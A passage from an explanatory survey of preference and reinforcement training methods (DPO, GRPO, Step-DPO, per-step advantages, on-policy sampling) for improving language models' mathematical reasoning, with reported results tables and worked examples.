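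Ordinary incorrect samples mostly contained faulty logic, while the convincing ones this model produced more often relied on a wrong fact or a misstated theorem inside an otherwise orderly argument. Di and colleagues then took three models already trained with GRPO and trained them further with DPO, using the models' own correct solutions as the preferred ones. The table shows average accuracy over five mathematics tests and two science tests.

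| Training | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.4% | 32.1% | 24.5% |
| GRPO, then DPO with ordinary errors | 38.9% | 28.3% | 24.0% |
| GRPO, then DPO with convincing errors | 39.9% | 32.7% | 24.8% |

Training on convincing errors gave better results than training on ordinary ones for all three models, but the improvement over GRPO alone was about half a point or less, and the 7-billion-parameter model's scores fell on three of the seven tests. The stronger finding is that training on ordinary errors made the models worse at this stage. After reinforcement learning, a model may have little left to learn from mistakes that are easy to spot, while DPO keeps lowering their probability, with the side effects described in the previous section. A convincing error also shares more of its text with a correct solution, which should make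 likelihood displacement worse, but here that risk did not outweigh the benefit of a closer comparison.

Even a convincing wrong solution consists mostly of unobjectionable text. In *Negative Self-Distillation*, Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to penalize the tokens tied to bad reasoning, without using an answer key. They had the model write an instruction that would induce bad reasoning on the problem, such as to act as a careless reasoner. For each token of an ordinary solution, they compared its probability with and without this instruction. If the instruction raised the probability from 0.4 to 0.6, they penalized the token in proportion to the 0.2 difference. They did not penalize a comma that was equally likely either way.

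Average accuracy across seven sets of mathematics problems rose by 2.3, 7.5 and 6.0 points for Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, respectively. Pei and colleagues trained and tested these models with thinking mode off, as Zhu and colleagues did, so part of the gain may come from restoring careful habits the models already had. The method also penalises whatever a careless reasoner would be more likely to write, even if it did not lead to a wrong answer in that solution.

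## Giving credit to single reasoning steps

A solution with nine sound steps and one bad one can end in a wrong answer. GRPO gives every token in that solution the same negative advantage, and DPO lowers the probability of all ten steps, except for any opening text that matches the correct solution word for word. To find the bad step, a developer can cut the solution off after each step, have the model finish it several times, and count how often it reaches the right answer.

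### What a step is worth

The table shows this for a solution to the problem about Natalia's clips that stops at 24, the figure for May. The counts are illustrative.

| Latest step | Correct continuations | Per-step advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the problem alone) | 2 of 8 | | |
| "In May she sold half as many clips as in April." | 4 of 8 | +0.25 | −0.58 |
| "Half of 48 is 24." | 6 of 8 | +0.25 | −0.58 |
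| "So the answer is 24." | none | −0.75 | −0.58 |

Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, define the advantage of step $i$ as the change in the chance of success that it brings:

$$A_i = Q(x, y_{1:i}) - Q(x, y_{1:i-1})$$

Here $Q(x, y_{1:i})$ is the probability that a continuation from problem $x$ and the first $i$ steps ends in the correct answer. The steps' advantages add up to the final reward minus the initial success rate, which is 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 in the example. GRPO divides this same −0.25 by the standard deviation and applies the result to every token. The per-step version distributes the −0.25 among the steps, and the two sound steps in the example get positive credit.

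With eight continuations, the standard error of a success rate near one half is 0.18. The two gains of 0.25 in the table could therefore easily be noise, but the fall of 0.75 is too large to be noise.

The result also depends on how the solution is finished. Setlur and colleagues mostly count a step as successful if at least one of five continuations is correct. Under that rule, the success rates of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 become 0.76, 0.97 and 0.999, so the advantages are +0.21, +0.03 and −1.00. Nearly all the credit and blame then falls on the step from which the model cannot recover. The estimates are also less noisy because most values are close to 1.

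### Cutting a wrong solution at its first pit

Setlur and colleagues use these values to build DPO pairs, following a method from Hwang and colleagues. They sample eight wrong solutions to each problem and draw five continuations after every step. In each wrong solution, they find the "first pit", the first step with the lowest value, which is usually the first step after which all five continuations fail. They cut the solution right after the pit and use the shortened text as the rejected response and a complete correct solution as the preferred one. They call training on these pairs per-step DPO.

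Cutting the solution off after the mistake keeps training from penalizing the later steps. If a model wrongly doubles 48 to get 96 and then computes 48 + 96 = 144, the addition is correct, and penalizing it could make the model worse at addition.

They also prove a theorem about a cleaner kind of pair. Both members share the same opening steps and differ only in the next one, and the preferred step is the one with the higher advantage, up to some randomness. DPO on such pairs has the same optimum as advantage-weighted reinforcement learning, which raises the log-probability of each sampled step with a weight of $e^{A/\beta}$:

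$$\pi^*(y_i \mid x, y_{1:i-1}) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x, y_{1:i-1})\; e^{A_i/\beta}$$

This is the formula behind ordinary DPO, with the text so far in place of the problem and the advantage in place of the reward. In the example, the model has found that half of 48 is 24, and it now adds 48 with probability 0.75 or stops with probability 0.25. Adding has an advantage of +0.25, and stopping has one of −0.75. With $\beta = 0.5$, the odds of adding rise by a factor of $e^2$, from 3 to 22, and the probability of adding becomes 0.96.

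The proof assumes that the opening steps and both candidate next steps come from the reference model, that the advantages are exact, and that the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula applied to the advantages. *GPO* (2025) states the same equivalence under similar conditions. The theorem explains why the method might work, but the pairs that Setlur and colleagues use in most of their experiments meet these conditions only loosely. The preferred solution usually starts differently from the rejected one, so DPO still pushes down the sound steps before the pit, and each step's value is a single yes or no from five attempts.

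### What "eight times the data" means

To measure the benefit, Setlur and colleagues had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems, with solutions, in the style of GSM8K and MATH. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on increasing amounts of this data and recorded the test error. With SFT on these solutions, the error fell roughly as $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH, where $D$ is the number of problems.

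The next experiment used the same problems with new solutions. The SFT model wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and up to four varied, correct ones went into the new training set. Training on these gave about the accuracy that SFT would have reached with twice as many problems. Adding per-step DPO matched SFT with eight times as many problems.

The multiples therefore compare amounts of data, and errors fall rather slowly as data grows. According to the fitted exponents, eight times the data removes about 27% of the errors on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. A model that scores 50% on MATH would reach about 55%, which is a useful gain but smaller than "eight-fold" suggests.

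The multiples also count only problems written by the large models and leave out the computation spent on sampling. If each wrong solution has five steps, sampling five continuations per step for eight wrong solutions adds 200 continuations per problem. The comparison favours per-step DPO when new problems are expensive to produce and sampling takes little computation.

In these experiments, ordinary DPO on pairs of whole solutions did not improve on SFT. It got worse as the number of problems grew, and tuning $\beta$ did not fully prevent this. Choosing pairs with very different wording helped a little, but per-step DPO remained clearly better. Per-step DPO also improved pass@5, so the gain did not come only from making the model more reliable on problems it could already solve in five attempts.

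### Steps that do no good in correct solutions

A solution with a correct answer can also contain a bad step. In one training problem, Betty wants a 100-dollar wallet and has half the money. Her parents give her 15 dollars and her grandparents give her twice that, so she still needs 5. One model's solution reached 5 but included a false statement that Betty needs 100 × 2 = 200 dollars in total, a figure it never used. SFT on this solution teaches the model to write such steps, and on another problem it might use the false figure and get the wrong answer.

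Setlur and colleagues kept the problems fixed and increased the number of model-written correct solutions from 10,000 to 50,000. Accuracy levelled off, and on GSM8K it eventually fell. They suspected that the spurious steps were the cause. To test this, they took steps that usually led the model to wrong answers and inserted them into correct solutions. Every solution still ended in the right answer, yet a model trained on these solutions did worse than the SFT model that had written them. Per-step DPO then improved accuracy by more than 6%.

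The per-step values show why this can work. In the solution about Betty's wallet, the claim about 200 dollars had the lowest advantage. Setlur and colleagues therefore tried a fuller version of their method that also cuts correct solutions at a low-value step and uses the shortened text as a rejected example. This reduced the test error on MATH at every data size.

The method fails when the model succeeds despite a spurious step. If most continuations contain the step and still reach the right answer, its estimated advantage is high, and training reinforces it. The advantage measures how much a step helps this particular model reach the answer, not whether the step is sound.

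A small experiment with the 125-million-parameter version of GPT-2 shows a related failure. The task is to print the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given end point. Only choosing the first node after the centre requires looking ahead, since the model can copy the rest from the input. SFT gradually memorised this choice for the training graphs, which did not help on new graphs. Per-step DPO sharply reduced the test error after 60 or 200 steps of SFT, but did not reduce it after 580. By then the model was solving the training graphs from memory, so the crucial choice no longer stood out from the others.

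### Comparing one step with another

In *Step-DPO*, Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) build pairs closer to the ones in the theorem. They collect wrong solutions with numbered steps, and GPT-4 or a person finds the first wrong step in each. The model then generates continuations from the steps before the error until some reach the right answer, and the first step of one of these is preferred over the wrong step. The loss is the ordinary DPO loss applied only to these two steps, given the problem and the steps before them.

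In the example, "Half of 48 is 24" would be part of the shared opening, which doesn't count toward the loss. The preferred step would be "48 + 24 = 72" and the rejected one "So the answer is 24".

GPT-4 marks steps that are wrong, even if the model often recovers from them. Setlur and colleagues instead use the model's continuations to find steps after which it tends to fail. Such a step may be correct but lead into algebra that the model cannot handle.

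Lai and colleagues used Step-DPO to train eight models with about 10,000 pairs, and all eight improved on MATH, by 1.0 to 3.0 percentage points. The largest gain was on a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, which went from 61.7% to 64.7%. They also compared Step-DPO with ordinary DPO, using 5,000 pairs for each. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 54.8% before training, 55.0% after DPO and 55.8% after Step-DPO. The 72-billion-parameter model scored 61.7%, 62.5% and 64.1%. Step-DPO did better than DPO on both models, but on the smaller one the difference was 40 problems out of 5,000.

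Other researchers do without an outside judge. *Reasoning Paths Optimization* (Chia, Chen and colleagues, 2024) starts from a correct solution and, at each step, samples continuations until one succeeds and one fails. The loss contrasts the two continuations and excludes the steps before them. Compared with the best other training method tested, this raised accuracy on GSM8K by 3.1 points for one 7-billion-parameter model and 2.5 points for a slightly larger one. On MATH, the gains were below one point.

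Step-DPO does not use anything after the first mistake. *Full-Step-DPO* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) instead trains on whole solutions and weights each step by a score, which is a separate network's estimate of how likely the step is to belong to a correct solution. Steps with high scores count more in preferred solutions and less in rejected ones. The table shows accuracy on each model's first attempt.

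| Model and test | Before | DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 77.7% | 70.7% | 79.6% | 81.4% |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B, MATH | 28.2% | 24.8% | 28.9% | 30.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-SFT, GSM8K | 78.5% | 62.3% | 80.1% | 82.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-SFT, MATH | 32.6% | 23.4% | 31.8% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT, GSM8K | 86.4% | 87.3% | 86.6% | 87.9% |
| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT, MATH | 51.7% | 51.7% | 52.9% | 53.2% |
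| Qwen2-7B-SFT, GSM8K | 88.3% | 27.3% | 88.4% | 89.3% |
| Qwen2-7B-SFT, MATH | 53.9% | 20.0% | 54.9% | 55.4% |

Full-Step-DPO has the best score in every row, but it weights steps more evenly than its name suggests. The scores lie between 0 and 1, and with the published setting, the most heavily weighted step in a solution counts at most 1.65 times as much as the least. If a rejected solution has two sound steps scored 0.9 and 0.8 and a bad one scored 0.1, the bad step gets 42% of the weight and the sound ones together get 58%. The weights in each solution also add up to one, so a long solution no longer has more influence on training just because it has more steps. Some of the gain over DPO may come from this scaling. In a test on one model, though, accuracy was highest when the weighting was moderately strong, which suggests that the scores themselves help.

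The collapse of plain DPO in the table is weak evidence against DPO in general, because when Lai and colleagues ran DPO on the same Qwen2-7B-SFT model, its MATH score rose slightly. They used 5,000 pairs, and their $\beta$ for Step-DPO at this model size was 0.4. Xu and colleagues used 16 pairs per problem and a $\beta$ of 0.05 for their own method. If they trained the DPO baseline in the same way, the model could drift much further from the reference model. Likelihood displacement, in which the probabilities of preferred solutions fall, could then do much more damage.

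Published scores also change when someone else runs the test. Xu and colleagues used the official script to evaluate the Step-DPO models that Lai and colleagues had released, and got 52.9% and 54.9% on MATH, compared with 54.1% and 55.8% in the original report. The starting models scored lower by about the same amount, so the gains were still 1.2 and 1.0 points. On two harder problem sets, however, Step-DPO lowered accuracy in five of eight comparisons, while Full-Step-DPO raised it in seven. These sets have 272 and 385 problems, so most of the differences amount to a few answers.

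*MDPO* (Lin, 2025) combines three kinds of preference pairs: whole solutions, continuations from a shared opening, and single steps with a calculation error that GPT-4 corrects. A step counts as unreliable if its estimated advantage is negative, meaning that continuations fail more often after it than before it. With only a few continuations, chance will often make a harmless step look unreliable. MDPO raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on GSM8K from 81.7% to 83.4%, compared with 81.9% for DPO and 82.1% for Step-DPO. On MATH, accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%, compared with 54.6% for DPO and 55.1% for Step-DPO.

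Training on whole solutions alone produced almost half of the gain on GSM8K, bringing the model to 82.5%. Part of the lead comes from the change of loss, since Lin's loss, unlike DPO's, has no reference model and uses the average log-probability per token. The single-step corrections helped most when the arithmetic was hard. They raised accuracy from 42.1% to 45.5% on a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, while Step-DPO reached 42.9%.

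### Step credit without step labels

Training with whole-answer rewards can assign some credit to steps on its own. For example, among the eight solutions to the clips problem from the first section, the two that reach 72 and the three that stop at 24 might all begin with the sentence "In May she sold 48 / 2 = 24 clips." GRPO's advantage is +1.73 for each correct solution and −0.58 for each incorrect one. The average across these five solutions is +0.35, so training raises the probability of this sound step even though most solutions that contain it fail.

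Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that, for any opening that several solutions in a group share, the total GRPO update is the same as if each shared token had been rewarded with the average reward of those solutions. The result requires every token in the group to have equal weight and only one update per batch. The original GRPO divides each solution's update by its length, which would make short solutions count more in the average. With several updates per batch, the clipping rule treats positive and negative advantages differently.

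The credit compares a solution's opening with the group's average, whereas the per-step advantage compares it with the previous step. A useless sentence after a good one therefore still gets positive credit, as long as the solutions that share it do well.

Sullivan and Koller checked how often solutions overlap while training a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Of 6,700 groups of six solutions, only 12 had no shared opening. This count is weak evidence of how much text the solutions shared, since a few common words are enough to count as overlap. The shared portion grew during training, probably because the solutions became less varied. Steps must also match exactly to count as shared. If one solution contains "Half of 48 is 24" and another "48 / 2 = 24", there is no shared step to average over, and any transfer of credit between them has to come from the network's shared parameters.

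They also see a flaw in this hidden credit. If three solutions in a group of six share an opening and earn 1, 0 and 0, while the others earn 0.5 each, the shared opening loses probability even though it leads to the best solution. Their remedy, λ-GRPO, divides the update for each token by the number of solutions that share it. This reduces the opening's loss of probability but changes the training objective, because the opening does lead to below-average rewards under the current policy. Over five tests, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 55.8% with λ-GRPO and 48.4% with GRPO in one setting, and 57.4% and 53.9% in the other. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, λ-GRPO scored higher than GRPO in one setting and slightly lower in the other.

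DPO has a similar reading. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive the DPO loss again, this time treating each token as a separate action. At the optimum, the log-ratio of a token satisfies

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the text so far, $a_t$ the next token and $V^*$ the best achievable future reward, including the penalty for leaving the reference model. Summed over a solution, the values in between cancel and leave the total reward minus the value of the problem itself. That value cancels between two solutions to the same problem, as $Z(x)$ did in the original derivation, and the usual DPO loss remains.

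When only the final answer earns a reward, the formula gives every earlier token credit for the change in value it causes. The value of an unfinished solution $s$ is $V^*(s) = \beta\log\big(1 + p(s)(e^{1/\beta}-1)\big)$, where $p(s)$ is the reference model's chance of success from $s$. In the first table, with $\beta = 0.5$, the two sound steps would become 1.6 and 1.4 times as likely, and the probability of stopping at 24 would fall to 17% of its original value. The model would then add 48 with probability 0.96, the same as with explicit per-step pairs.

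In principle, DPO on whole solutions can identify the faulty step. But this describes the optimum, which requires preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model with finite rewards, a policy flexible enough to fit them, and data in which the same step appears in many different solutions. The loss on one pair depends only on the sum of the log-ratios, so lowering the probability of a sound step in the rejected solution can reduce the loss just as well as lowering the probability of the mistake.

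Measurements during training suggest that step-level credit matters. Setlur and colleagues found that ordinary DPO raised success rates only at irrelevant steps, whereas per-step DPO raised them at every step. *Se-DPO* (2026) found that the fifth of tokens with the largest implicit rewards early in DPO training had only limited overlap with the top fifth at the end. At least early in training, then, the largest implicit rewards are a poor guide to which tokens matter.

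### The price of a step label

Explicit step labels avoid this uncertainty but take much more computation than checking an answer. With $M$ solutions per problem, $K$ steps per solution and $N$ continuations per step, a developer has to sample on the order of $MNK$ texts instead of $M$. For 32 solutions with five steps each and eight continuations per step, that means 1,280 continuations per problem. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains its step scorer on 3,600 solutions and checks each step with at least eight continuations. At five steps per solution, this would take at least 144,000 continuations. Setlur and colleagues estimate that reproducing all their experiments would take about 1,000 hours on machines with eight H100 processors.

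Xu and colleagues trained their scoring network with less computation. They sampled 32 solutions per problem and labelled every step as good if the final answer was correct and bad otherwise, without generating any continuations. Many of these labels are wrong, but a sound step tends to appear in correct solutions as well as incorrect ones, so the network can learn to score it higher than a step that appears mostly in incorrect ones. This resembles the averaging in GRPO, except that the network can also match steps that are worded differently. Producing the labels took 8.5 hours of processor time. When Xu and colleagues used the network to pick the best of 15 solutions, basing the labels on more continuations changed the accuracy by only about one point.

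## Where the compared solutions come from

Labels on individual steps help only if the model still writes those steps. Every update changes what the model writes, so solutions that contain its typical mistakes at the start of training may contain few of the mistakes it makes later.

### Fresh samples and fixed data

Suppose a model mostly fails on the clips problem by doubling 48 and answering 144. A developer collects pairs with 144 as the rejected answer, and DPO soon makes that mistake rare. The model now fails mainly by stopping at 24. None of the fixed pairs contains this mistake, so training keeps lowering the already low probability of 144 and affects 24 only through shared parameters. On-policy data, meaning solutions sampled from the model being trained, would contain the new mistake about as often as the model makes it.

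Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, put this into a formula. In their analysis, one small DPO step changes the log-ratio of a solution $y$ in proportion to

$$d(y)\,\big(W(y) - W_\theta(y)\big)$$

where $d(y)$ is how often the solution occurs in the pairs, $W(y)$ is how often it wins its comparisons, and $W_\theta(y)$ is how often the current log-ratios predict that it will win. For a correct solution that always wins, the difference is the familiar weight in the DPO gradient, which shrinks as the solution's lead grows. A solution outside the data has $d(y) = 0$ and gets no update. The loss therefore has many optimal policies, which agree on the relative odds of the solutions in the data and can differ arbitrarily on all others.

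This analysis leaves out the effects of shared parameters. When Kim and colleagues took one training step on a single preference pair, a response similar in meaning to the preferred one also became more probable. Training on a fixed dataset can therefore also raise the probability of solutions that aren't in it.

Fresh samples matter more in some tasks than in others. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, trained models to write replies of a certain length, an artificial task in which they could measure success exactly. They varied how many samples the model drew before each round of training. With small batches, most updates used text from a very recent version of the model, while large batches were partly out of date by the time training reached the end of them. Small batches led to faster learning and better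 results when the reward favoured very short replies, which the starting model seldom wrote, but batch size hardly mattered when the reward favoured replies of average length.

The same pattern appeared in a toy problem with ten-token responses. On-policy data helped most when the best responses were improbable under the starting model. As the policy moves towards such responses, its outputs soon become quite unlike the original data. If this carries over to mathematics, on-policy data should matter more for problems the model seldom solves than for those it usually gets right.

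Generating samples takes a lot of computation, so developers often train on the same samples more than once. In the short-reply task, PPO did about as well with eight updates per sample as with one, probably because its clipping rule limits the influence of stale samples. A method that simply raised the probability of the best samples improved with two updates per sample but did worse with many more. Tajwar and colleagues also found that combining fresh samples with the DPO loss beat both DPO on fixed data and PPO on the tasks that required a large change, though none of their experiments involved mathematics.

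### Why new samples can help without new labels

In the experiments on reply length, the reward model that scored the fresh samples was trained on the same preference data that DPO used directly. The results are odd because sampling from the language model and scoring the samples with such a reward model adds no information about what people prefer.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that DPO on the fixed data and reinforcement learning against the learned scores end in the same policy if the scoring network and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions and the optimiser always finds the exact optimum. In practice, reinforcement learning usually works better. To compare several explanations, they trained models to summarise online posts, using the DPO loss for both methods to rule out the effect of different optimisers. The explanation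 that held up best was a gap between generating and verifying. On many problems, a rule for recognising a good answer is simpler than a procedure for producing one, so a model can learn the rule from fewer comparisons. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are optimal for some simple rule.

This gap is extreme in school mathematics. From a single pair in which a solution ending in 72 is preferred to one ending in 144, a programmer could infer the rule "accept any solution that ends in 72". This rule correctly judges the final answer of every solution the model will ever write to that problem. DPO on the fixed pair only compares those two texts, while on-policy training with an answer check applies the rule to each new solution the model writes.

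The argument is weaker for learned scores. Developers commonly build scoring networks from the same architecture as the policy, so it isn't obvious that these networks learn a simple rule. Swamy and colleagues present their explanation only as the one with the least evidence against it.

### How fresh the samples need to be

Reinforcement learning draws new samples for every batch, while iterative DPO draws them only once per round. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, compared the two approaches on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They ran six rounds of DPO on about 8,000 of the harder MATH problems, pairing correct with incorrect solutions. Accuracy had nearly stopped improving after three rounds, so they raised the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.0, and then to 1.2 for the last round. The more varied samples brought further gains. Other teams trained SimpleRL-Zero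 and PURE-VR with reinforcement learning on the same problems. Minerva Math and OlympiadBench are harder problem sets, and all figures are percentages.

| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | AMC23 | AIME 2024 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 37.5 | 16.7 | 32.0 |
| Six rounds of DPO | 74.8 | 35.3 | 36.9 | 67.5 | 26.7 | 48.2 |
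| SimpleRL-Zero | 77.2 | 33.5 | 37.6 | 62.5 | 33.3 | 48.8 |
| PURE-VR | 79.8 | 36.8 | 41.9 | 60.0 | 20.0 | 47.7 |

The averages are almost equal, but they give two small contests as much weight as the larger tests. AMC23 has 40 problems and AIME 2024 has 30, and DPO's lead over PURE-VR on the two together is five problems. On the other three tests, DPO averages 49.0%, SimpleRL-Zero 49.4% and PURE-VR 52.8%. Tu and colleagues took the SimpleRL-Zero scores from its developers' report rather than rerunning the tests. Six batches of fresh samples were probably enough for most of the gain, though reinforcement learning still seems to have had some advantage.

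DPO used less computation than PURE-VR or SimpleRL-Zero. Its six rounds took just under a day on four A800 processors, while PURE-VR took a day on eight A100s and SimpleRL-Zero took a day and a half on 32 H100s. No run spent the same number of updates on a single fixed batch, so these results don't isolate the benefit of fresh solutions. The closest test comes from Pang and colleagues, who gained more than twice as much from a second round as from doubling the pairs in the first.

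Some models gain more than others from training on their own samples. In a separate experiment, Tu and colleagues ran a single round of DPO on several models and averaged their scores over four tests. When they built the pairs by checking final answers against an answer key, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 56.7% to 63.0%, but Llama-3.1-8B rose only from 25.4% to 25.7%. They also tried pairing the best and worst solutions as scored by networks they had trained on mathematics. These pairs brought Qwen2.5-7B to 62.2% or 62.8%, depending on the network, nearly as high as with the answer key.

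### Learning from two weak solutions

Solutions can also come from other models, including weaker ones. Under the delta learning hypothesis, which Geng and colleagues proposed in 2025, preference training can improve a model even when both solutions in a pair are worse than its own, because the improvement depends on the gap in quality between them.

A small calculation shows how this can work. Suppose a strong student correctly halves 48 in 90% of its attempts at the clips problem and doubles it in the rest. A weaker model A halves it in 70% of its solutions, and a still weaker model B in 40%. If halving and doubling are the only two options, SFT on A's solutions changes the student's log-odds of halving in proportion to 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so the student gets worse. DPO with A's solutions preferred to B's subtracts the same expression for B:

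$$(0.7 - 0.9) - (0.4 - 0.9) = 0.7 - 0.4 = +0.3$$

The student's own rate cancels out in the subtraction, and the first update makes halving more likely. The update also reinforces anything else that A does more often than B, whether or not it helps with mathematics.

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, tested the hypothesis on mathematics with Nvidia's reasoning model Nemotron-8B as the student. They took solutions from two weaker models of the s1 family, with 7 and 3 billion parameters, and always labelled the larger model's solution as preferred, without checking either answer. DPO on these pairs improved the student about as much as DPO on checked pairs from DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model. SFT showed the difference that the calculation predicts, as training on the 7-billion-parameter model's solutions made the student worse and training on DeepSeek-R1's made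 it better.

Lee and colleagues then kept the 3-billion-parameter model as the source of rejected solutions and used increasingly strong models, up to 49 billion parameters, for the preferred ones. The student's scores in mathematics hardly changed, but its scores in science and programming rose steadily. The researchers suggest that the student was already good at mathematics and had little room to improve. When a language model graded the solutions from 1 to 5, the gap between preferred and rejected solutions in step coherence (how well each step follows from the last) grew from 0.96 to 2.08 points.

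Such grades can also help select pairs. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps in grades produced about the same accuracy on hard mathematics as training on the full set of 16,500. Step coherence was the most reliable basis for choosing pairs. Even 1,000 pairs gave gains of up to about two points.

### How much the correct answer matters

Lee and colleagues varied whether the preferred and rejected solutions were correct. They sampled solutions from a 4-billion-parameter model and built four sets of pairs from the same 3,500 problems: correct preferred to incorrect, both correct, both incorrect, and incorrect preferred to correct. The student's accuracy in mathematics was about 71.1% before training. It rose to 73.0% with the usual arrangement, correct preferred to incorrect, and to 71.9% with pairs of incorrect solutions. The other two sets gave accuracies in between, so even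 preferring incorrect solutions to correct ones seemed to help.

Lee and colleagues conclude that much of what the student learns comes from the quality of the reasoning, not from the final answer. This makes the last result hard to explain. Swapping the labels of a pair exactly reverses its DPO gradient at the start of training, so if one order improves accuracy, the other should at first reduce it. Unless the incorrect solutions happened to contain the better reasoning, some of the gain must have another cause. The squeezing effect could contribute, since it acts whichever solution the developer rejects. So could chance, since the four results differ by only 1.1 points. The student had also already been trained extensively in reasoning, and a model with less of that training might depend more on correct labels.

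General preference data, such as people's choices between chatbot replies, reflects tone and thoroughness as well as accuracy, and Tajwar and colleagues note that judges tend to prefer much longer responses. DPO will reinforce these traits along with any careful calculation. Whether mathematics improves should depend on how often the preferred reply also contains the better working.

General-purpose scoring networks can often recognise correct mathematical working. *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* (Dokmeci, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used several to compare a model's GSM8K solutions with the reference solutions, and the best network scored an incorrect solution above the reference in only about 3% of cases. But preference data from ordinary conversation may contain little mathematics to judge, and success in conversation is a poor guide to success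 in mathematics. Kim and colleagues, for instance, trained the supervised version of Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, on general preference data. When they replaced the preferred replies with the best of the model's own samples, and did so again after a first round of training, the resulting model beat one trained with ordinary DPO in 58.6% of comparisons, but that win rate doesn't measure whether the model got better at arithmetic.

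### Making mistakes on purpose

If the gap between the preferred and rejected responses is what matters, a developer can also create it deliberately. In *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2025) took the human-written solutions to the GSM8K training problems and replaced every digit in a step with a random one, so "48 / 2 = 24" might become "73 / 9 = 50". Given the problem and the earlier, correct steps, the original step is the preferred response and the corrupted step is the rejected one. This method requires no sampling or answer checking.

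The table shows accuracy for Falcon2-11B, an open model. AQuA is a multiple-choice algebra test with 254 questions.

| Training of Falcon2-11B | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 31.5% |
| SFT on the human solutions | 55.4% | 30.7% |
| SFT, then DPO with corrupted digits | 58.9% | 35.0% |
| SFT, then DPO with steps from Gemma-2B | 53.7% | 29.9% |
| SFT, then DPO with steps from Llama-7B | 56.1% | 30.7% |

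Corrupting digits at random worked better than using steps from weaker models, even though those steps look more like real mistakes. Lahlou and colleagues also corrupted the digits in the weaker models' steps, in case some were correct, so the comparison isn't quite between artificial and natural errors. Those pairs differ in wording as well as in numbers. When only the digits differ, the shared opening cancels in the loss, and much of the training concentrates on which number comes next. This may be why the method helps even though few models would write "73 / 9 = 50" at that point.

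Preference training with corrupted digits also improved a second model, Mistral-7B, raising its GSM8K score from 38.5% to 42.7%, compared with 39.1% for SFT alone. But corrupting digits can only teach a model to avoid wrong numbers. A solution that stops at 24 has no numerical error, so changing digits can't produce that mistake.

Other developers keep the model's own solutions but choose more carefully which ones to compare. In *Probability-Consistent Preference Optimization for Enhanced LLM Reasoning*, Yang, Ren and colleagues (2025) pair each wrong solution with a correct one that differs from it by only a few edits and has similar probabilities for the tokens they share. After two rounds of ordinary DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 81.9% on GSM8K with these pairs and 81.7% with pairs chosen only by final answer. On MATH-500 the scores were 31.8% and 30.0%, a difference of nine problems.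 Close matches might have made likelihood displacement worse, but they did not lower accuracy here.

Dokmeci and colleagues aimed for variety instead. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct list five different approaches to each problem and write one solution for each. Training on these solutions with DPO gave an accuracy of 79.3% on GSM8K, averaged over five passes, compared with 76.8% for training on ordinary samples. On MATH-500 the gain was only 0.6 points. Listing the approaches added only about 3% to the computation.

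### Why medium-difficulty problems carry the most signal

A problem contributes to any of these methods only if the model's solutions to it differ. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the average number of correct–incorrect pairs among $G$ samples is

$$G(G-1)\,p\,(1-p)$$

If each solution has probability $p$ of being correct, eight samples give an average of 14 pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution at $p = 0.5$, about 5 at $p = 0.1$ or $0.9$, and about 0.6 at $p = 0.01$. GRPO's updates are also largest when half the solutions in a group are correct. Developers therefore often select problems that the model solves about half the time. For example, Dokmeci and colleagues kept only problems on which two or three of the five solutions were correct.

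Training on such problems all the time may not be best. Li, Chen and Lu (2026) tested this in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, using GRPO on GSM8K with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. For each problem, the current model wrote eight solutions, and the problem counted towards the update only if the number of correct solutions fell within a set range. One version kept the range at three to five throughout. A staged version started at five to seven and moved to harder ranges whenever accuracy on held-out problems stopped improving. The table gives average test accuracy over three runs.

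| Problems used for training | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| All problems | 64.44% |
| All problems, from easy to hard in a fixed order | 65.22% |
| Only those with 3–5 of 8 correct | 64.49% |
| Staged, up to those with 2–4 of 8 correct | 65.91% |
| Staged, plus 100 updates on those with 1–3 of 8 correct | 64.05% |

Training only on medium problems gave no better final accuracy than training on all of them, so any benefit of such a filter is the computation it saves on problems that would contribute little. Moving on to somewhat harder problems gave the best result in all three runs, and going one stage further lowered accuracy each time.

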